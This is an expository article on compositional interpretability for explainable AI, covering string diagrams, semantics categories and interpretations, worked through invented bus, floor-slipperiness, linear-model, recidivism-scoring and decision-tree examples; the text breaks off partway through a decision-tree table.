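# Compositional interpretability: judging and explaining AI models through string diagrams

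## The problem of opaque models and the language of string diagrams

Compositional interpretability is a formal account of when people can understand an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It covers models ranging from short lists of rules to neural networks. Neural networks, which are used in chatbots and image recognition, learn a task by adjusting up to trillions of numbers called parameters. An analyst first draws the model as a string diagram, a formal drawing in which boxes are processes and wires are the variables that pass between them. The model counts as interpretable to the extent that the parts of the diagram, and the ways they combine, have meanings that people understand.

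*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) proposed a compositional account of interpretability as a contribution to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to describe in human terms how machine learning models work and why they give particular outputs. Such descriptions are most needed where an output directly affects someone's life, as in medical diagnosis, lending, hiring and bail.

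### Black boxes and opaque models

Tull and colleagues distinguish two obstacles to understanding a model that everyday use of the phrase "black box" combines. In their terms, a model is a black box when a person does not know what function it computes, perhaps because a company keeps the formula secret. A model is opaque when the person knows the full function but still cannot make sense of it because it is too complex or obscure, so publishing a secret formula does not make a model less opaque.

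US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It seems to be a black box because its owner hasn't released the formula, rather than because the model is opaque. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, experts designed the score by hand around surveys with more than 130 factors, and its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the owner released it.

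Large neural networks are the opposite case. Anyone can download GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, and inspect every parameter. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers can also record the activity of every neuron (one of the network's small computing units), silence or stimulate it, and try any input. Yet one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An engineer can calculate that neuron's value exactly, trace every weight that feeds it, and still have no description of its role that would help predict the model's next answer.

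How much of a network stays opaque depends partly on the tools. In 2023, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026, using modern AI tools, Cammarata estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes a preliminary figure of roughly 90% on a related measure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but warns that the rise from 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison.

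Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that labeling single neurons will ever guarantee a complete understanding of a model, because a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something else in combination with others. His doubt is directly relevant to compositional interpretability, which requires the combinations to have meanings as well as the parts.

### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can read

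Most of XAI responds to opacity with post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to explain a trained model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the explanation may be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that mattered most to the output. Saliency maps are a form of feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income, a number that users read as its contribution to the result.

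The two dominant feature attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case and reports the coefficients. SHAP also fits a simple model around one case, but chooses it so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players according to what each contributed. Counterfactual explanations instead identify a small change to the input that would have altered the outcome, such as $1,000 less debt on a refused loan application. None of these methods requires knowing what the inner parts of the model mean.

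An intrinsically interpretable model needs no separate explanation method, because its own structure serves as the explanation. Rudin gives an example in which the whole model is a list of three if-then rules that use a person's age, sex and number of prior offences to predict arrest within two years. Tull and colleagues point out that the literature has no precise definition of this class, just examples (linear models, decision lists, decision trees, scoring systems) that qualify only when they are small. Their proposal is partly an attempt to supply a definition.

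In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that these need not be less accurate. Her objection to explaining an opaque model instead is that the explanation cannot be completely faithful to what the model computes. If it were, it would be equal to the model, people could use it on its own, and the original would have been interpretable all along. An explanation that people need alongside an opaque model must therefore misrepresent that model somewhere, and they generally cannot tell where. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and a judge deciding a single case does not know whether the explanation for that case is correct.

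An explanation can match a model's outputs overall while misdescribing parts of the calculation that produces them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race, but all three are correlated in the data Rudin has worked with. An explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could therefore reproduce the model's outputs quite accurately while describing a calculation that the model never performs. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history.

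Saliency maps fall short in another way, because they show which part of a picture a network uses but not how the network uses it. Rudin compares the map for an image classifier's evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky with the map for its evidence that the same picture contains a transverse flute, and the two look essentially the same.

Tull and colleagues add two criticisms from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben and colleagues. Methods that alter inputs and observe the outputs often test a model far from its training data, where its outputs reveal little. Many methods also depend on the assumption that a network has learned human concepts and stores them in particular neurons, although nothing in ordinary training requires this.

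Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as a simplified copy, and weaker against narrower statements. For example, "The applicant's postcode cannot affect this output" may be exactly true of a model, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about it. The argument also allows for an exact redescription of the same function in better chosen parts, in which case Rudin would say that the model had turned out to be interpretable. Compositional interpretability depends on these two possibilities because it works out what follows from the model's own structure.

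### Who made the proposal, and what they built on

Sean Tull, Robin Lorenz, Stephen Clark, Ilyas Khan and Bob Coecke wrote the proposal while working at Quantinuum's Oxford office. Honeywell's quantum computing operations and the software firm Cambridge Quantum merged in 2021 to form the company, according to CNA's *Honeywell's Quantinuum valued at $17.6 billion as shares rise in Nasdaq debut*. Tull, Lorenz and Clark outlined the idea in a two-page abstract, *Towards Compositional Interpretability*, while the full article was still in draft.

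This theory of AI interpretability comes from a quantum computing company, and the link between the two fields is the notation. Physicists and computer scientists had spent two decades developing diagrams for quantum processes, where a wire is a quantum system and a box is an operation on it. One product of that work, the ZX-calculus, is complete for pure quantum processes, which means that whenever two diagrams describe the same process, a series of redrawing steps turns one into the other. Coecke helped found this tradition and has since extended it to musical notation in *Quantum concept music from categorical quantum mechanics* (2025).

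String diagrams had also been used in linguistics. In 2010 Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Clark published a theory of sentence meaning in which grammar determines how word meanings connect. A computer can learn the word meanings from data, while the pattern of connections comes from the grammar and stays visible. People who build such models commonly have the intuition that explicit structure makes a model easier to understand, and Tull and colleagues wanted to make that intuition precise.

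Compositional interpretability comes closest to what the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Lipton distinguishes this from simulatability, which requires that a person can hold the entire model in mind at once. The difference matters for large models because nobody can do that with thousands of parts, but each part, and each way of joining parts, might still make sense.

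Quantinuum has an interest in the result because its engineers already describe quantum programs as circuits, and a theory based on string diagrams applies to quantum AI models with little extra work. In June 2024, the company announced the article as the first known theoretical framework for assessing the compositional interpretability of AI models (Quantinuum, 2024), a modest claim because the article introduced the term.

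### How to read a string diagram

String diagrams come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they compose, but readers need very little of it to follow the drawings. Tull and colleagues draw the diagrams from bottom to top. Each wire represents a variable, and each box represents a process. For example, a box labelled f with wire A entering at the bottom and wire B leaving at the top takes an A and produces a B. A box may have several inputs and outputs.

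Boxes combine in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, the output wire of f becomes the input wire of g, provided that both wires carry the same variable. This is written g ∘ f, meaning "f, then g". In parallel, f and g sit side by side and act on separate wires, written f ⊗ g. A plain wire is the process that changes nothing, and wires may cross. Every larger diagram is built by repeating these steps.

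Moving a box on the page doesn't change the process as long as its connections stay the same. For example, if f and g sit on separate wires, one can slide above the other. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) quotes Coecke and Aleks Kissinger's statement of this principle, "Only connectivity matters". A written formula must specify the order and the brackets, so further equations are needed to establish when two formulas are equal. Many of those equations hold automatically in a diagram.

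Some boxes lack wires on one side. A state has no input and supplies the rest of the diagram with, for example, a particular value of A or a probability distribution over its values. An effect has no output. The most important effect is discarding, which throws a variable away. Tull and colleagues draw it with the electrical ground symbol. Copying takes one wire in and sends two wires of the same variable out. Copying a variable and then discarding one of the copies is the same as a plain wire.

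Discarding also defines a class of boxes called channels. A box is a channel when running it and then discarding all its outputs is the same as discarding its inputs, so if nobody uses the outputs, the process might as well not have run. Discarding one output of a box with two outputs leaves the box's marginal on the other output.

### Functions, stochastic matrices and quantum channels

A string diagram specifies how its boxes connect but not what kind of process they represent. Tull and colleagues call a kind of process, together with its rules for composition, a semantics category. Three semantics categories matter for AI models.

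**Functions.** Each wire is a set of possible values and each box is a function, so g ∘ f means applying f, then applying g to the result. Copying sends x to the pair (x, x), and a state is a single value. Neural networks can be described this way, with each wire carrying a list of n real numbers and each box turning one list into another.

With **stochastic matrices**, each wire is a finite set of values, and a box gives the probability of each output value for each input value. These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1 for each input, which is the condition for the box to be a channel. For a function, copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running the function on each copy, but for a random process the results usually differ. For example, two copies of one fair coin flip always agree, while two separate flips agree only half the time.

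In diagrams of **quantum channels**, each wire is a quantum system, typically a qubit, whose states are 2×2 density matrices, which are positive matrices of complex numbers with diagonal entries that add up to 1. A box is a linear map that turns density matrices into density matrices, even when it acts on only part of a larger system. Discarding a system means taking the partial trace, the quantum counterpart of summing over a variable. There is no general copying box, because no quantum operation can duplicate an arbitrary state.

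### A worked example with two matrices

An invented example with buses uses most of these operations. Let X be the weather, Y the state of the road and Z the arrival of the bus. Box M takes the weather to the road, and box N takes the road to the bus. Each is a 2×2 stochastic matrix, with one row per input:

| Box | Input | Probabilities of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| M | dry | clear 0.9, jammed 0.1 |
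| M | rain | clear 0.4, jammed 0.6 |
| N | clear | on time 0.8, late 0.2 |
| N | jammed | on time 0.3, late 0.7 |

Placing N above M on the page gives N ∘ M, a single box from weather to bus. The rule for composing stochastic matrices is to multiply along each path and add up over the wire in the middle:

(N ∘ M)(z | x) = Σ_y N(z | y) · M(y | x)

In rain, the bus is late with probability 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50. In dry weather, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25. The composite box therefore has the rows (0.75, 0.25) for dry weather and (0.50, 0.50) for rain. The road is not an input or output of this box, because Y is now an internal wire.

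To keep the road in view, copy Y before it enters N and let one copy run up to the top:

```
    Y        Z
    |        |
    |      +---+
    |      | N |
    |      +---+
    |        |
    +---o----+     copy Y
        |
      +---+
      | M |
      +---+
        |
        X
```

Taken as a whole, this drawing is one box K with a single input and two outputs. It gives the joint probability of each state of the road and each arrival, K(y, z | x) = N(z | y) · M(y | x):

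| Weather | Clear, on time | Clear, late | Jammed, on time | Jammed, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| rain | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Now suppose we discard the output Y. For stochastic matrices, discarding a wire means summing over its values, which statisticians call summing out a variable. In rain, the bus is on time with probability 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50 and late with probability 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50. On a dry day, the sums are 0.75 and 0.25. These are again the rows of N ∘ M.

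The diagram gives the same answer without arithmetic. Discarding Y puts a ground symbol on one of the two copies. A copy with one branch discarded is a plain wire, so this leaves M followed by N. Discarding Z instead puts the ground symbol on top of N. Since N is a channel, the symbol passes down through it to the other copy, which leaves M alone. This matches the table, where the entries for rain add up to 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40 for a clear road and 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60 for a jam. Neither derivation used the numbers in the boxes, so both hold for every pair of stochastic matrices whose inputs and outputs match the diagram, and for functions too.

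## How to write a model as a diagram and assign meanings to its parts

Tull and colleagues base their definition of a model on the separation used in the bus example, between the connections in a diagram and the numbers in its boxes. An analyst first decides which parts a model has and how they connect, then decides what each part computes, and finally adds meanings. The order matters because a model can be mathematically complete before anyone has given its parts a meaning.

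Tull and colleagues' standard example is a model that predicts how slippery the floor outside a house will typically be, depending on the season. They supply its wires, boxes, sets of values and labels, but the functions and numbers below are made up.

### Choosing the parts

The analyst starts with a signature, which consists of variables, generators and equations. A generator is a basic box with a list of input variables and a list of output variables. An equation sets two diagrams built from the generators equal to each other. The slipperiness model has five variables (Se, Sp, R, W and Sl), four generators (f, g, h and k) and no equations:

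```
            Sl
            |
          +---+
          | k |
          +---+
            |
            W
            |
       +---------+
       |    h    |
       +---------+
         |     |
         Sp    R
         |     |
       +---+ +---+
       | f | | g |
       +---+ +---+
         |     |
         +--o--+     copy Se
            |
            Se
```

The letters are abbreviations to help the reader. Within the signature they are bare symbols, and A to E would serve equally well.

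In practice, analysts usually draw one diagram, whose wires and boxes become the variables and generators, instead of writing out a signature. They choose how much detail to draw. A neural network can be a huge diagram of individual neurons, a smaller diagram of larger units, or a single box, and Tull and colleagues accept all of these as starting points.

Equations narrow down what the parts may do. Suppose the analyst adds two states to the signature, "autumn" on the wire Se and "off" on the wire Sp, together with the equation f ∘ autumn = off. An implementation in which the sprinkler runs in autumn then no longer fits the signature. Trained models often satisfy such equations only approximately. Tull and colleagues give the example of a classifier f, which takes inputs X to labels L, and a further box, Data, for the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Their equation requires that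 drawing an input from the data and running f on a copy of it gives Data back:

Data(x, l) = f(l | x) · Σ_l′ Data(x, l′)

A perfect classifier would satisfy this exactly. A trained one usually comes close at best.

The signature generates the structure category, which is the collection of all diagrams you can build from the generators, plain wires, crossings, copying and discarding. It includes the drawing above, h on its own, k placed on top of h with sprinkler and rain as free inputs, and ten copies of the whole model side by side. Two drawings count as the same diagram if you can turn one into the other in a finite number of steps, each applying either the usual rules for redrawing or one of the signature's equations. Many language models have a separate diagram for each text instead of a single main diagram, and the structure category contains all of them.

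### Choosing what the parts compute

The analyst next picks a semantics category. For the slipperiness model, Tull and colleagues pick functions between sets. A structure-preserving map, which category theorists call a functor, then assigns a set to each variable and a function to each generator. Double brackets mark the result, so ⟦k⟧ is the function that implements the box k. "Structure-preserving" means that the map respects both ways of combining boxes:

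⟦k ∘ h⟧ = ⟦k⟧ ∘ ⟦h⟧ and ⟦f ⊗ g⟧ = ⟦f⟧ ⊗ ⟦g⟧

It also maps copying to copying and discarding to discarding. The analyst therefore has to choose functions only for the four boxes, and these determine the function for every other diagram. The analyst can choose any functions with the right inputs and outputs, as long as any equations in the signature still hold.

In the example, Se is a set of four elements (w, sp, su and a), Sp is the set {0, 1}, and R, W and Sl are all the real numbers, ℝ. The invented functions are these. The function f gives 1 for su and 0 for everything else, while g gives 5, 3, 1 and 8 for w, sp, su and a. For the other two boxes, h(s, r) = r + 5s, and k(x) = x/10, except that k replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. Running the model on each input fills in every wire:

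| Se | Sp | R | W | Sl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| sp | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| su | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| a | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |

A compositional model consists of a signature, a semantics category and a functor between them. This definition is standard in categorical logic, where treating a model as a map from syntax to semantics goes back to William Lawvere's 1963 work.

The same signature can have different implementations. In the category of stochastic matrices, f could give the sprinkler a 0.9 probability of being on in summer. The analyst would then have to sort rainfall into a finite number of bands, because wires in that category carry finite sets. Quantum channels could not implement this diagram as it stands, because the diagram copies Se.

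Someone who had only the symbols and the table could reproduce every output without learning that the model was about floors.

### Adding labels and meanings

To interpret the model, the analyst needs a collection of terms that people understand, which Tull and colleagues call ℍ. They organise ℍ like a signature, with terms for variables and processes, but leave it to the researcher, the user or the person receiving the explanation to decide which terms are "human-friendly". A diagram of cardiac measurements might therefore have an interpretation for a cardiologist but not for the patient.

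The abstract interpretation labels the variables "season", "sprinkler", "rain", "wetness" and "slipperiness". It labels the generators f, g, h and k "sprinkler activation", "average rainfall", "total moisture" and "inducing slipperiness". These labels belong to the diagram and do not depend on the functions, so they stay the same even if retraining the model changes all the numbers.

The concrete interpretation assigns meanings on the semantic side, mostly to the values that a wire can carry:

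| Variable | Label | Meanings of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Se | season | w is winter, sp spring, su summer, a autumn |
| Sp | sprinkler | 0 is off, 1 is on |
| R | rain | r is r mm of rain if r is above 0, otherwise no rain |
| W | wetness | r is r mm of water on the ground if r is above 0, otherwise dry |
| Sl | slipperiness | a number from 0 to 1 is a degree of slipperiness; other numbers have no meaning |

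It can assign meanings to functions as well, such as the particular function from seasons to rainfall that implements g.

### Why 0.5 means nothing until someone names its wire

Three of the five wires carry real numbers. On the rain wire, 0.5 means half a millimetre of rain. On the wetness wire, it means half a millimetre of water on the ground, and on the slipperiness wire, it means a floor halfway up the slipperiness scale. Without the wire's label, 0.5 is just an element of ℝ and has none of these meanings. Tull and colleagues give the example of two variables labelled "brightness" and "size", both implemented as ℝ, where 0.5 could be a medium brightness or a medium size.

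Their solution is to give meanings to values and functions only together with the variables at each end. Formally, the concrete interpretation starts from **C**_G, a version of the semantics category **C** that contains the same processes but tags every input and output with a variable from the signature. Functions need the tags as much as values do. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged is a plain wire if it runs from rain to rain, but if it runs from rain to wetness, it represents the substantive and rather doubtful claim that all the rain stays on the ground.

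*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* restates the definition without the tags and interprets the semantics category directly. Read literally, this later version would force brightness and size to share a label, because both are ℝ. An analyst who uses it has to distinguish them some other way, for instance by treating them as two separate copies of the real numbers.

### Checking the labels against the functions

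The abstract and concrete interpretations must agree wherever both exist. If the label on k is "inducing slipperiness", then the concrete reading of the function ⟦k⟧, taken as a process from wetness to slipperiness, must also be "inducing slipperiness". The same goes for variables. Mathematicians say that the diagram of these mappings commutes, meaning that going from a generator straight to its label gives the same term as going to its function and then reading the function.

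If training had instead produced the function 1 − x/10 for k, wetter floors would come out less slippery, and an analyst might read the function as "water improves grip". That reading would contradict the label, so the two readings together would not be an interpretation.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* describes what can go wrong without the condition. If people label parts from the diagram alone, they haven't checked that the parts do what the labels suggest, and they can give different labels to two parts that behave identically because the parts sit in different places. If people describe only the behaviour, they don't learn how the model produces it, and they can give the same description to parts that work differently.

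The condition is limited because it only compares readings that somebody has already made. If an analyst labels k but never looks at the reversed function, there is no concrete reading of ⟦k⟧ to contradict the label, so the mistake goes undetected. The definition also allows an analyst to copy the label and call it a concrete reading. Agreement is informative only if the evidence for the concrete reading is independent of the label, such as a test of what happens to slipperiness when wetness rises.

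### Partial and complete interpretations

Most interpretations are partial, because people understand some parts of a model and not others. A generator can have a label only if all its input and output variables have labels. If nobody knew what W stood for, the boxes h and k would lose their labels too, since "total moisture" describes a process that ends in a known quantity. Only f and g would still have labels.

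An interpretation is complete when every variable and every generator has a label. It is a complete concrete interpretation when every possible value of every variable also has a meaning. The slipperiness example does not quite meet the second standard, because Sl ranges over all real numbers and only those from 0 to 1 have a meaning. Replacing ℝ with the interval from 0 to 1 would fix this, and the invented k only takes values in that interval anyway.

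Even a complete concrete interpretation covers only part of the semantics category. There are 16 possible functions from four seasons to two sprinkler settings, and the example gives a meaning to only one of them. The other 15 need no meaning because they do not appear in the model.

The difference between labels for wires and meanings for values matters most for quantum models. A designer can label a qubit with a concept as easily as any other wire. But a qubit's possible states correspond to the points of a solid ball, and for most concepts nobody knows what every point should mean. Two qubits together are even harder to interpret, because most of their joint states are entangled and do not split into one state for each qubit. Tull and colleagues conclude that a quantum model can have a complete interpretation while a complete concrete one remains out of reach. They think the labels, along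 with the kinds of explanation that depend only on the diagram, may be enough.

### When the meanings combine as the parts do

The definition of an interpretation gives meanings only to individual parts and values. It does not connect the meaning of k ∘ h to the meanings of k and h, even though compositional interpretability is supposed to cover how parts combine. Tull and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a stricter version, called a functorial interpretation. In this version, the human terms have their own rules of composition, so ℍ is itself a category, and the concrete interpretation preserves composition. The label for any diagram then follows from the labels of its boxes.

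In the slipperiness model, the concrete interpretation reads both 0 and −3 on the rain wire as "no rain". With the sprinkler on, the invented function h turns 0 into 5 and −3 into 2, so "no rain, sprinkler on" leads to 5 mm of water in one case and 2 mm in the other. The ordinary definition permits this. The stricter, functorial one does not, because it requires the meaning of the result to follow from the meanings of the inputs and the box. Changing h to treat negative rainfall as zero would remove the conflict. Because the function g never produces a negative number, the problem appears only when someone reuses h on its own, not when they run the model on the four seasons.

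Tull and colleagues find the functorial version attractive but do not adopt it, because the terms people use for most AI models are not organised well enough to form a category. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* treats functors as the ideal but accepts partial maps as a practical concession. Not requiring a functor admits more models, but it leaves the central idea, that meanings combine, partly to the reader's common sense.

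### Compositional frameworks

Two models can have equally complete interpretations but differ greatly in what people can do with their parts. Tull and colleagues use the term "compositional framework" for the calculations with a model's parts that yield something meaningful.

The smallest framework covers input-output models. People can feed in a value, such as autumn, and read off an output, such as 0.8. They can also ignore some of the outputs or, if the semantics allows it, feed in a probability distribution. With many models, people can do nothing more. Tull and colleagues give the example of linear regression with few variables, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. They consider it perfectly interpretable because every weight has a label, but see no obvious further use for the weights on their own.

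Statistical models also allow conditioning, which means revising probabilities given evidence. Suppose the four seasons are equally likely and someone reports that the floor's slipperiness is above 0.5. Only summer and autumn produce that result, so each now has probability 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The probability that the sprinkler is on rises from 0.25 to 0.5. This calculation runs from the top of the diagram to the bottom, opposite to the direction in which the boxes compute.

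Causal models allow still more operations, including interventions, which replace one box and leave the rest unchanged. A plain statistical model can have the same diagram, numbers and labels as a causal one. Someone could replace a box in it too, but the altered diagram would generally be unrelated to what would happen in the world. A framework therefore depends on the structure's status, such as whether it is causal, as well as its shape, and an interpretation does not record that status. Language models have a different framework, in which users compute a representation of a text and then apply boxes that stand for questions about it.

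Frameworks are one way to explain "rich" in the description of compositionally interpretable (CI) models. In their introduction, Tull and colleagues reserve the term CI for models with many interpreted processes that people can take apart and recombine in a number of ways. The benefits they expect from CI models depend on this, because a person needs parts inside the model to compute a new quantity from them or to explain an output by what happened inside. Later in the article, however, they define a CI model as one with a complete interpretation, without mentioning richness. In the simplest possible case, the two descriptions differ on whether a model is CI.

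### One box labelled "loan decision"

A bank could draw its lending model as a single box labelled "loan decision", with a wire at the bottom labelled "application" and a wire at the top labelled "decision". Every variable and generator has a label, so the interpretation is complete. The concrete interpretation is complete too, because each possible application form is readable and the output is either "approve" or "refuse". The labels also agree with the function, which decides loans. By the shorter definition, this is a CI model, even though an applicant couldn't use the diagram to find out why the bank refused the loan. The same definition covers any neural network with readable inputs and outputs.

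*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* similarly objects that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. It proposes that each label include enough detail to reconstruct what its component does.

In their earlier two-page abstract, Tull and colleagues require the interpreted structure to be interesting in its own right, "neither a black box, nor a fully connected" neural network. They also treat compositional interpretability as a matter of degree. Rule-based models and networks that read a text one word after another have a modest degree of it, and interpreted causal models and text circuits have more. On this view, the loan box has almost none, because its interpretation is complete but covers almost no structure.

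This rules out the loan box itself, but it is less clear what else it rules out. According to the full article, a trained network would become a CI model if researchers could find rich interpretations for its parts, though the authors think this is unlikely. Full connection would therefore not disqualify a network, although the abstract suggests it does. The number of boxes is not a reliable test either. The bank could draw two boxes, "assessment" followed by "verdict", with a wire called "assessment result" between them. If the first box does all the computation and the second only passes the answer along, the diagram has twice as many boxes but explains no more than before.

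A model's framework alone does not determine whether the model is interpretable. The loan box belongs to the framework of input-output models, but Tull and colleagues also place linear models and decision trees there, their standard examples of interpretable models. A linear model differs from the loan box because its diagram shows the separate weights from which anyone can work out the answer. Its labelled parts therefore reveal more of the calculation, but neither the definition of an interpretation nor the notion of a framework measures this difference.

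In linguistics, people have long argued over a more general form of the problem, which is whether compositionality has any empirical content. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, points out that a process is compositional only relative to a chosen set of rules, and that some choices make the property vacuous. Duneau adapts several tests for whether a set of rules is vacuous. One is systematicity, which requires that swapping parts of the same type between known examples produces new ones. The slipperiness model passes if people may set rain and sprinkler directly. From "8 mm of rain, sprinkler off" and "1 mm of rain, sprinkler on", they can form "8 mm of rain, sprinkler on" and compute 13 mm of water. The loan box and the version with two boxes both fail, because swapping one whole application for another gives nothing new. Duneau designed the test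 for rules of language, and it is better at detecting vacuous rules than at confirming that rules are informative. The bank can pass it by splitting the input wire into "income" and "debt", which lets people recombine incomes and debts but leaves the box just as opaque.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) formally defines part of the idea of a framework. It gives a model a second signature, whose boxes are queries, or questions that people use the model to answer. A functor assigns each query a process in the semantics category. The paper calls the queries abstract when each one also corresponds to a diagram built from the model's own parts, and the implementation of that diagram gives the answer. In the slipperiness model, "wetness given season" corresponds to the diagram that copies the season, runs f and g, and feeds the results to h. If the model is reduced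 to a single box from season to slipperiness with the same four outputs, it answers "slipperiness given season" just as accurately, but it has no diagram for wetness.

Queries let us state exactly what a detailed model offers that a single box lacks. They do not determine which questions are worth including, since any signature can serve as a list of queries. If the only query is whether the bank will lend, one box answers it completely. If applicants are also entitled to know whether their income or their existing debts led to a refusal, the bank needs a model with parts that answer that question. The applicants, the bank or the law decide whether to include that question.

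## Testing linear models, scoring systems and decision trees

The definition allows a single box labelled "loan decision", so it needs to be checked against models that people already find readable. Tull and colleagues draw the standard examples, linear and rule-based models, as string diagrams.

### A linear model as weight boxes and a sum

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

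L(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

In the diagram, each input enters at the bottom on its own wire and passes through a box that multiplies it by its weight wᵢ. The bias is a state, a box with no input. An addition box sums the weighted inputs and the bias, and the prediction leaves at the top. Every wire carries a real number. The weights and the bias are the generators learned in training, while addition is the same in every linear model.

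Suppose a bike-hire company predicts a day's rentals from D, the number of days since the start of 2011, and T, the temperature in degrees Celsius. With invented weights of 4 and 80 and a bias of 1,000, the prediction for day 500 at 15 degrees is 1,000 + 4 × 500 + 80 × 15 = 4,200 rentals. Tull and colleagues interpret each weight as the strength of association between its input and the output, so here each day adds 4 rentals and each degree adds 80. The bias is the prediction for day 0 at 0 degrees. Every wire and generator has a label, so the interpretation is complete. The concrete interpretation has a small gap, as it did in the slipperiness model, because the model predicts −1,400 rentals for day 0 at −30 degrees, and a negative number of rentals has no meaning.

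The labels on the weights are less reliable than they look. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that a weight, such as that of vaccination in a model of flu risk, can change sign when the modeller adds or removes other inputs. In a made-up example, the risk of flu is 10% for a young, unvaccinated person, old age adds 30 percentage points, and vaccination subtracts 5. Old people make up 90% of the vaccinated but only 10% of the unvaccinated. A linear model with both inputs gives vaccination a weight of −5 points. If the modeller removes the age wire and fits the model again, the weight becomes +19, because the average risk is 32% among the vaccinated and 13% among the unvaccinated.

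"Strength of association between vaccination and flu" is a fair label for the weight box in both diagrams, but a reader can only use the weight if they know which other inputs the model had. This dependence is awkward for a definition that gives each part its meaning separately.

### One person, two rearrest models

For rule-based models, Tull and colleagues borrow two examples from Rudin. Both predict whether someone will be arrested again, and a machine learning algorithm produced each of them from data. One is a scoring system, which adds up points for the rules that a person meets. Take someone aged 22 at release with three prior arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance (a town or county by-law):

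| Rule | Points available | Points for this person |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 | 0 |
| A prior arrest for a local ordinance | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **3** |

In Rudin's conversion table, a score of 3 means an 88.1% risk of arrest within three years. The percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so a score of 1 means a 50% risk.

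The diagram has three input wires, for the number of prior arrests, the local ordinance record and age. It copies the number of arrests to two rule boxes and age to two more. Each rule box returns 1 for true or 0 for false, and a points box above it turns a 1 into that rule's points and leaves a 0 as 0. An addition box then adds the points to give the score. The part of the diagram above the rule boxes is a linear model whose inputs are the rules' true-or-false outputs.

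The other example is a decision list, which predicts arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

1. The person is aged 18 to 20 and male.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The person has more than three prior offences.

If we count each arrest as an offence, our 22-year-old fails the first rule because of age, meets the second and fails the third. In the diagram, each rule is an "and" box whose inputs are the rule's conditions. The three boxes output 0, 1 and 0, which go into a box called "first". This box returns the first input that isn't zero, or zero if there is none, so the output is 1, meaning "predict arrest". Since all three rules lead to the same prediction, Tull and colleagues note that an "or" box would also work.

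The "first" box fails for some other lists. If a list began with "if aged over 60, predict no arrest" and that prediction was coded as 0, the box would skip the rule even when it applied and could return a later rule's 1. The analyst can avoid this by coding every prediction as a nonzero number.

If the same person were 24, the score would still be 3, but none of the three rules would apply. The scoring system would give an 88.1% risk of arrest within three years, while the rules would predict no arrest within two. Both models are readable, so anyone can see that they conflict because the scoring system has an age band ending at 24 and the rules have one ending at 23.

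The scoring system also shows that a correct diagram can have a wrong label. Tull and colleagues describe its output as convictions within two years of release, whereas Rudin describes it as arrests within three. The difference matters to a judge because an arrest doesn't always lead to a conviction. The rules and points are the same under both labels, so nobody could find the mistake by studying the boxes.

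### Why exactly one leaf of a tree contributes

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds an output. People read a tree by following one branch and ignoring the others. A string diagram can't skip a branch, because every box processes something on every run, so Tull and colleagues send a true/false flag along with the input.

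They adapt a tree from a textbook by Christoph Molnar that predicts bike rentals from the same D and T as above. The bottom box holds the question "at most 400 days since 2011?". A "yes" leads to "at most 100 days?" and a "no" leads to "at least 11 degrees?", which makes four leaves. Each wire below the leaves carries a pair (x, b), where x is the whole input and b is the flag. A question box Q copies x to both of its outputs and sets the two flags as follows:

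- flag on the "yes" wire = b and Q(x)
- flag on the "no" wire = b and not Q(x)

A leaf box returns its number if its flag is 1 and 0 otherwise. An addition box at the top sums the leaves' outputs.

Take day 500 at 15 degrees. The input enters the bottom box with the flag set to 1.

| Question box | Flag in | Answer | Flag on "yes" wire | Flag on "no" wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 400 days? | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
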